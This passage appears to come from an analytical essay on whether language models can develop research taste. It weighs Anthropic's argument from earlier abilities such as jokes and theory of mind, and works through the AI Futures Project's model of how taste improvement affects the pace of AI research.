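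Ullman's deeper objection, which would apply even to a model with a perfect score, is that people judge a mind partly by the process that produces its behaviour. A recorded voice that wishes customers a nice day isn't being kind, although a person saying the same words might be. One can therefore trust false-belief tests for children, who learn from far less language, and still doubt them for models. Kosinski, following Alan Turing, thinks that if a machine behaves as though it understands other minds, it matters little in practice whether it really understands them. De Haan and colleagues also treat acting as if one has a skill as equivalent to having it.

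Better tests can show how widely a model's success extends, but they can't fully settle that disagreement, because it is partly about what "having" an ability means. Kouwenhoven and colleagues would credit a model with theory of mind only if it did equally well whether the character's belief was true or false. None of the four OLMo 2 models meets that standard. GPT-5's results on interactive tasks are stronger evidence of a general skill, because the model had to plan what each character would see. But its uneven performance across settings suggests the skill is still less dependable than a person's.

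## Arguing from earlier abilities to research judgement

Anthropic cites jokes, theory of mind and linguistic riddles as precedents for research judgement. In *When AI builds itself*, it suggests that research taste might be one more ability that AI systems fail at for a time and then get good at. Its argument has three premises:

1. Language models once failed at explaining jokes, theory of mind and linguistic riddles, and later became good at them.
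2. Early evidence, which Anthropic itself calls narrow, shows that models' research judgement is improving.
3. Research judgement is similar enough to the three earlier abilities for their history to be a guide.

Anthropic states the first two premises and leaves the third implicit. It concludes only that research judgement might follow the same path. But the argument gives no date, so it is hard to refute. If models still chose research directions badly in 2030, they could still be failing only "for a time".

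Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether today's training methods and architectures can produce the ability to choose which problems to work on. In one of its three scenarios, progress stalls because more data and compute can't supply the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Further progress would then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models.

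Anthropic thinks this scenario is unlikely, because every ability it can measure has followed the same upward curve so far, including some that are hard to define. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Many Anthropic staff also think that Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

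These are closer precedents for research judgement than jokes are, because they come from real technical work. But another Claude judged whether the coding tasks had succeeded, and people still supplied the goals. An argument from every ability Anthropic can measure also leaves out the abilities that are hardest to measure, including choosing research goals.

### Whether the list came after the successes

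The first premise has better support for jokes and false-belief tests than for riddles. Models now explain many jokes well and pass most false-belief tests, though they fail some altered versions. For riddles, the cryptic crossword results end in June 2024, when models still missed most of the clues.

Anthropic doesn't say how it chose its examples. Someone who looks only among abilities that models have mastered can find three examples even if models have mastered very few. To see how much this matters, let $q$ be the share of early failures that models overcome within five years, and suppose that every value of $q$ is equally likely at first. The expected value is then 50%. If someone drew three abilities at random from a list written in advance, and models had overcome all three failures, the estimate would rise to

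$$\frac{3+1}{3+2} = 80\%.$$

If someone chose the three because models had succeeded at them, the estimate would stay at 50%, since choosing them that way gives three successes whatever $q$ is.

This objection applies less to theory of mind than to jokes, because the standard tests for theory of mind are older than the models. A fairer test would be to list the abilities that models lack today, including research judgement, and check the whole list in a few years.

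Such a list would probably include abilities that improve slowly, such as picking the funnier of two captions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but the three measures that showed this were mostly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects automatically, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

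### Explaining a joke and choosing a research programme

Someone explaining a joke has the finished joke and usually knows that somebody found it funny, whereas choosing a research programme means comparing projects that nobody has carried out, and the right choice depends on facts that nobody knows yet.

Research choices also vary in scope. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about TastyBench, compares strategic taste to picking a mountain to climb and tactical taste to choosing the route. Anthropic's main evidence for its second premise is the rise in its next-step scores, which concern tactical taste, so it is weak evidence about strategic taste.

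The table compares the abilities on four features that probably affect how easily a model can learn them.

| Ability | Text to learn from | Feedback | Agreement among people | Need for unwritten knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a joke | Many jokes, fewer explanations | Quick and fairly clear | Usually high on how the joke works | Low |
| Predicting a false belief | Very many stories about what people think | Quick and clear | High on standard stories, lower on some altered ones | Low |
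| Solving a cryptic clue | Many clues with answers | Quick and very clear | Almost complete | Low |
| Picking the funnier caption | Many captions with readers' votes | Quick, but specific to one audience | Moderate, and low for close pairs | Some |
| Choosing the next experiment | Many papers, few records of failures | Hours to months, often noisy | Often low | Moderate |
| Choosing a research programme | Few records of rejected options | Years, and hard to interpret | Unknown, probably low | High |

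The three abilities on Anthropic's list are the easiest in the table by almost every measure. This weakens the third premise and gives a reason to expect slower progress on research programmes than on single experiments, though it doesn't show that models can't learn the other abilities.

Disagreement among experts is a practical problem for training because a developer who pays researchers to label good proposals may get contradictory labels. In the TASTE study, Baig and colleagues found that researchers with medium or weak confidence agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance, both before and after discussion.

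A more lasting difference may be that research judgement depends on unwritten knowledge. *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into three factors: the number of experiments, the insight drawn from each, and the quality of the choice of what to explore. Good choices depend partly on experience of what has worked, and much of that experience is never published. It also goes out of date as the field changes. A sense of which training methods are promising may be useless in three years, whereas a pun works the same way for decades. A model that has read every published paper would still need a way to keep learning from new experiments.

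### Whether records and results can supply the feedback

An optimist can reply that feedback on research exists and that models learn from it, as models trained on citations and experimental results have done. AI research is especially suited to this kind of training because many of its experiments run entirely on computers. If 1,000 agents each ran one experiment an hour, they would produce 24,000 results a day, including the failures that papers leave out.

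The objection to this reply is that citations partly reflect fame and an experiment can't show whether its problem was worth solving. More data of the same kind would therefore teach a model to reproduce these errors more precisely.

An imperfect reference can still be useful. Suppose ideas' true values and their reference scores are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. A judge who could see the true values of 100 ideas would pick one about 2.5 standard deviations above average. A model that predicted the reference scores perfectly would pick one whose true value was about 1.25 standard deviations above average. That is a large gain over choosing at random, but the model could not improve further without a better reference. The gain would shrink if the people writing the ideas learned to write for high scores.

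So these references could help models develop some research judgement, probably more about single experiments than about whole programmes. A programme may need five years to show its worth, so developers can't generate thousands of results a day to train models to choose between programmes.

Some sceptics think models are held back less by poor references than by a lack of agency, meaning control over the experience they learn from. They note that people also learn scientific judgement from noisy and incomplete feedback. During pre-training, a model predicts text that other people wrote, and its predictions don't affect what it reads next. It learns from the consequences of its own actions only in later training, mostly through reinforcement learning on tasks that somebody else set.

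Some sceptics argue that a learner gets better at the decisions it makes itself. If the biomedical team always assigns the project, its agent may become very good at building citation tools without learning whether they were worth building. These sceptics also think that later training mostly refines what a model learned in pre-training, so it would be a poor way to create the independent taste that lets a great scientist reject what a whole field believes. They would let models choose what to learn from as early in training as possible.

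This argument could explain why models have improved faster at mathematics than at long-term research. When a model works on a proof, it chooses its own route and can check many of the steps. But the models trained on citations and experimental results learned a good deal from comparisons they had no part in making, so some kinds of research judgement don't require agency. A direct test would be to let one model choose, run and learn from a set of small projects, train another on written records of the same projects, and compare the two models' choices in a new field.

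Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, is more optimistic. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he writes that AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another over the last ten years. He takes two remaining ones seriously: models have difficulty learning continually from experience, and they need much more data than people do. He says he would not be very surprised if AI had so far come only a small fraction of the way to human level on either.

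Even so, Kokotajlo thinks much larger versions of current systems could plausibly automate almost all AI research. A company could make up for slow learning by collecting experience from all its agents at once, and faster research would soon produce whatever methods were missing. But this last step assumes that research can speed up a lot before models have good judgement, and faster experiments will help less if choosing directions is the bottleneck.

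A lack of impressive ideas from models is also weak evidence against steady progress. Suppose people notice an idea only if it is two standard deviations better than the average researcher's, and each model's ideas vary in quality as much as researchers' do. If the average idea rises over four model generations from four standard deviations below the human average to one below, the chance that a given idea gets noticed rises from one in a billion to one in 740. Most users would see no change, although the models had covered three-quarters of the distance to the human average. Measuring judgement directly avoids this problem, which is one reason to build tests such as TASTE even while models do badly on them.

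### Research taste as a number in a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, needs a figure for how fast AI's research taste will improve. Its model splits AI research into coding and taste, which includes setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model forecasts when AI will automate coding at a leading company, then when AI will match the company's best researcher in taste, and finally how fast AI will improve after that.

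Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, explains the unit in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A researcher with five times as much taste gets five times as much value from the same experiment compute, so doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments. The gain from faster coding is limited, because even a team that could write any program instantly would have to wait for computers to run its experiments. Lifland recalls that, in the model, unlimited coding labour with today's taste speeds up research about 15-fold.

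The developers estimate the growth of AI taste from two quantities. The first is how many times better the best researcher at an AI company is than the median one. Their median estimate, based mainly on surveys, was 3.7. The second is how quickly AI moves through that human range as effective compute grows. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the software that uses it.

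They had no good direct measurements of the second quantity for taste, so they looked at how quickly AI had crossed the human range on various other measures. This is a numerical version of Anthropic's argument and has a similar weakness. AI is easiest to compare with humans in subjects with clear answers, and it may cross the human range more slowly in research taste.

#### A worked example

The example leaves out growth in computing power and improvements in coding, so only taste speeds up research. Each time software becomes ten times as efficient, AI taste grows by a factor of $10^m$, and the total research effort needed so far grows by a factor of $10^\beta$. The exponent $\beta$ represents how ideas become harder to find. Lifland's median estimates from December 2025 give $m = 0.248$ and $\beta = 0.315$.

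For taste to double, software has to become $2^{1/0.248} \approx 16$ times as efficient. Reaching that efficiency takes about $16^{0.315} \approx 2.4$ times as much accumulated research effort. Research now runs twice as fast, because taste has doubled, so the next doubling takes $2.4/2 \approx 1.2$ times as long as the last one. In general, the ratio is

$$2^{\beta/m - 1} = 2^{0.315/0.248 - 1} \approx 1.21.$$

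If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 14 months and the third about 17. If $m$ were larger than $\beta$, each doubling would be quicker than the one before, which the project calls a taste-only singularity. The estimates are so uncertain that this happened in 38% of the simulations.

In AI Futures Project's earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. The project attributes most of the change to its new estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. This is a major reason the newer model gives a lower chance of very fast progress after AI automates coding.

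The developers revised their estimates again in an August 2026 AI Futures Project update. Lifland raised his estimates of the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 and of the ratio of best to median researcher from 3.7 to 4. His colleagues Brendan Halstead and Kokotajlo use higher rates. The table shows how much these differences matter if the December example used Lifland's earlier estimates and $\beta$ stays at 0.315. Under those assumptions, $m$ is proportional to the rate times the logarithm of the ratio.

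| Estimates | Rate | Best to median | $m$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Five doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.248 | 1.21 | 7.5 years |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.288 | 1.07 | 5.7 years |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.357 | 0.92 | 4.3 years |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.375 | 0.89 | 4.1 years |

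Three people who work on the same model therefore disagree about whether taste alone would make progress slow down or speed up. The full model also includes growth in compute and better coding, so the table is not their forecast. The August version also accounts for the training needed to apply each software improvement, which makes very fast progress less likely.

#### Checking the rate against tests

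Lifland made his revision because of a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results on that evaluation's tasks, which have checkable answers. Yet Opus 5 did no better than guessing on the main version of TASTE. Both results could be right if models learn to choose experiments with clear outcomes long before they can judge whole proposals. In that case, the rate for checkable tasks would be too high to apply to the rest of research taste.

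Jaffe and Sherburn's test comes closest to the model's unit of any with published results, because it measures how efficiently AI models use computing time. They found that this efficiency doubles every three months, a 16-fold gain each year. With $m = 0.248$, even a fortyfold yearly increase in effective compute would raise taste only about 2.5-fold. Either taste is improving much faster than the December estimates implied, or the test measures something that improves faster than taste, such as skill at a fixed kind of experiment.

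Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* separately estimates, with "huge error bars", that ten times as much effective compute moves AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of human professionals. The AI Futures model places its top researcher about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so $m = 0.248$ corresponds to about 1.35 standard deviations. The two figures are close, but both depend heavily on judgement. Using 1.2 instead of 1.35 would make each doubling take about 35% longer than the last, rather than 21%.

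METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't need such an estimate because it treats taste and software engineering as a single skill. As a result, its model can forecast when AI will automate research, but not how fast progress would be afterwards. In the AI Futures model, that speed depends on how far AI's taste rises above that of the best researchers.
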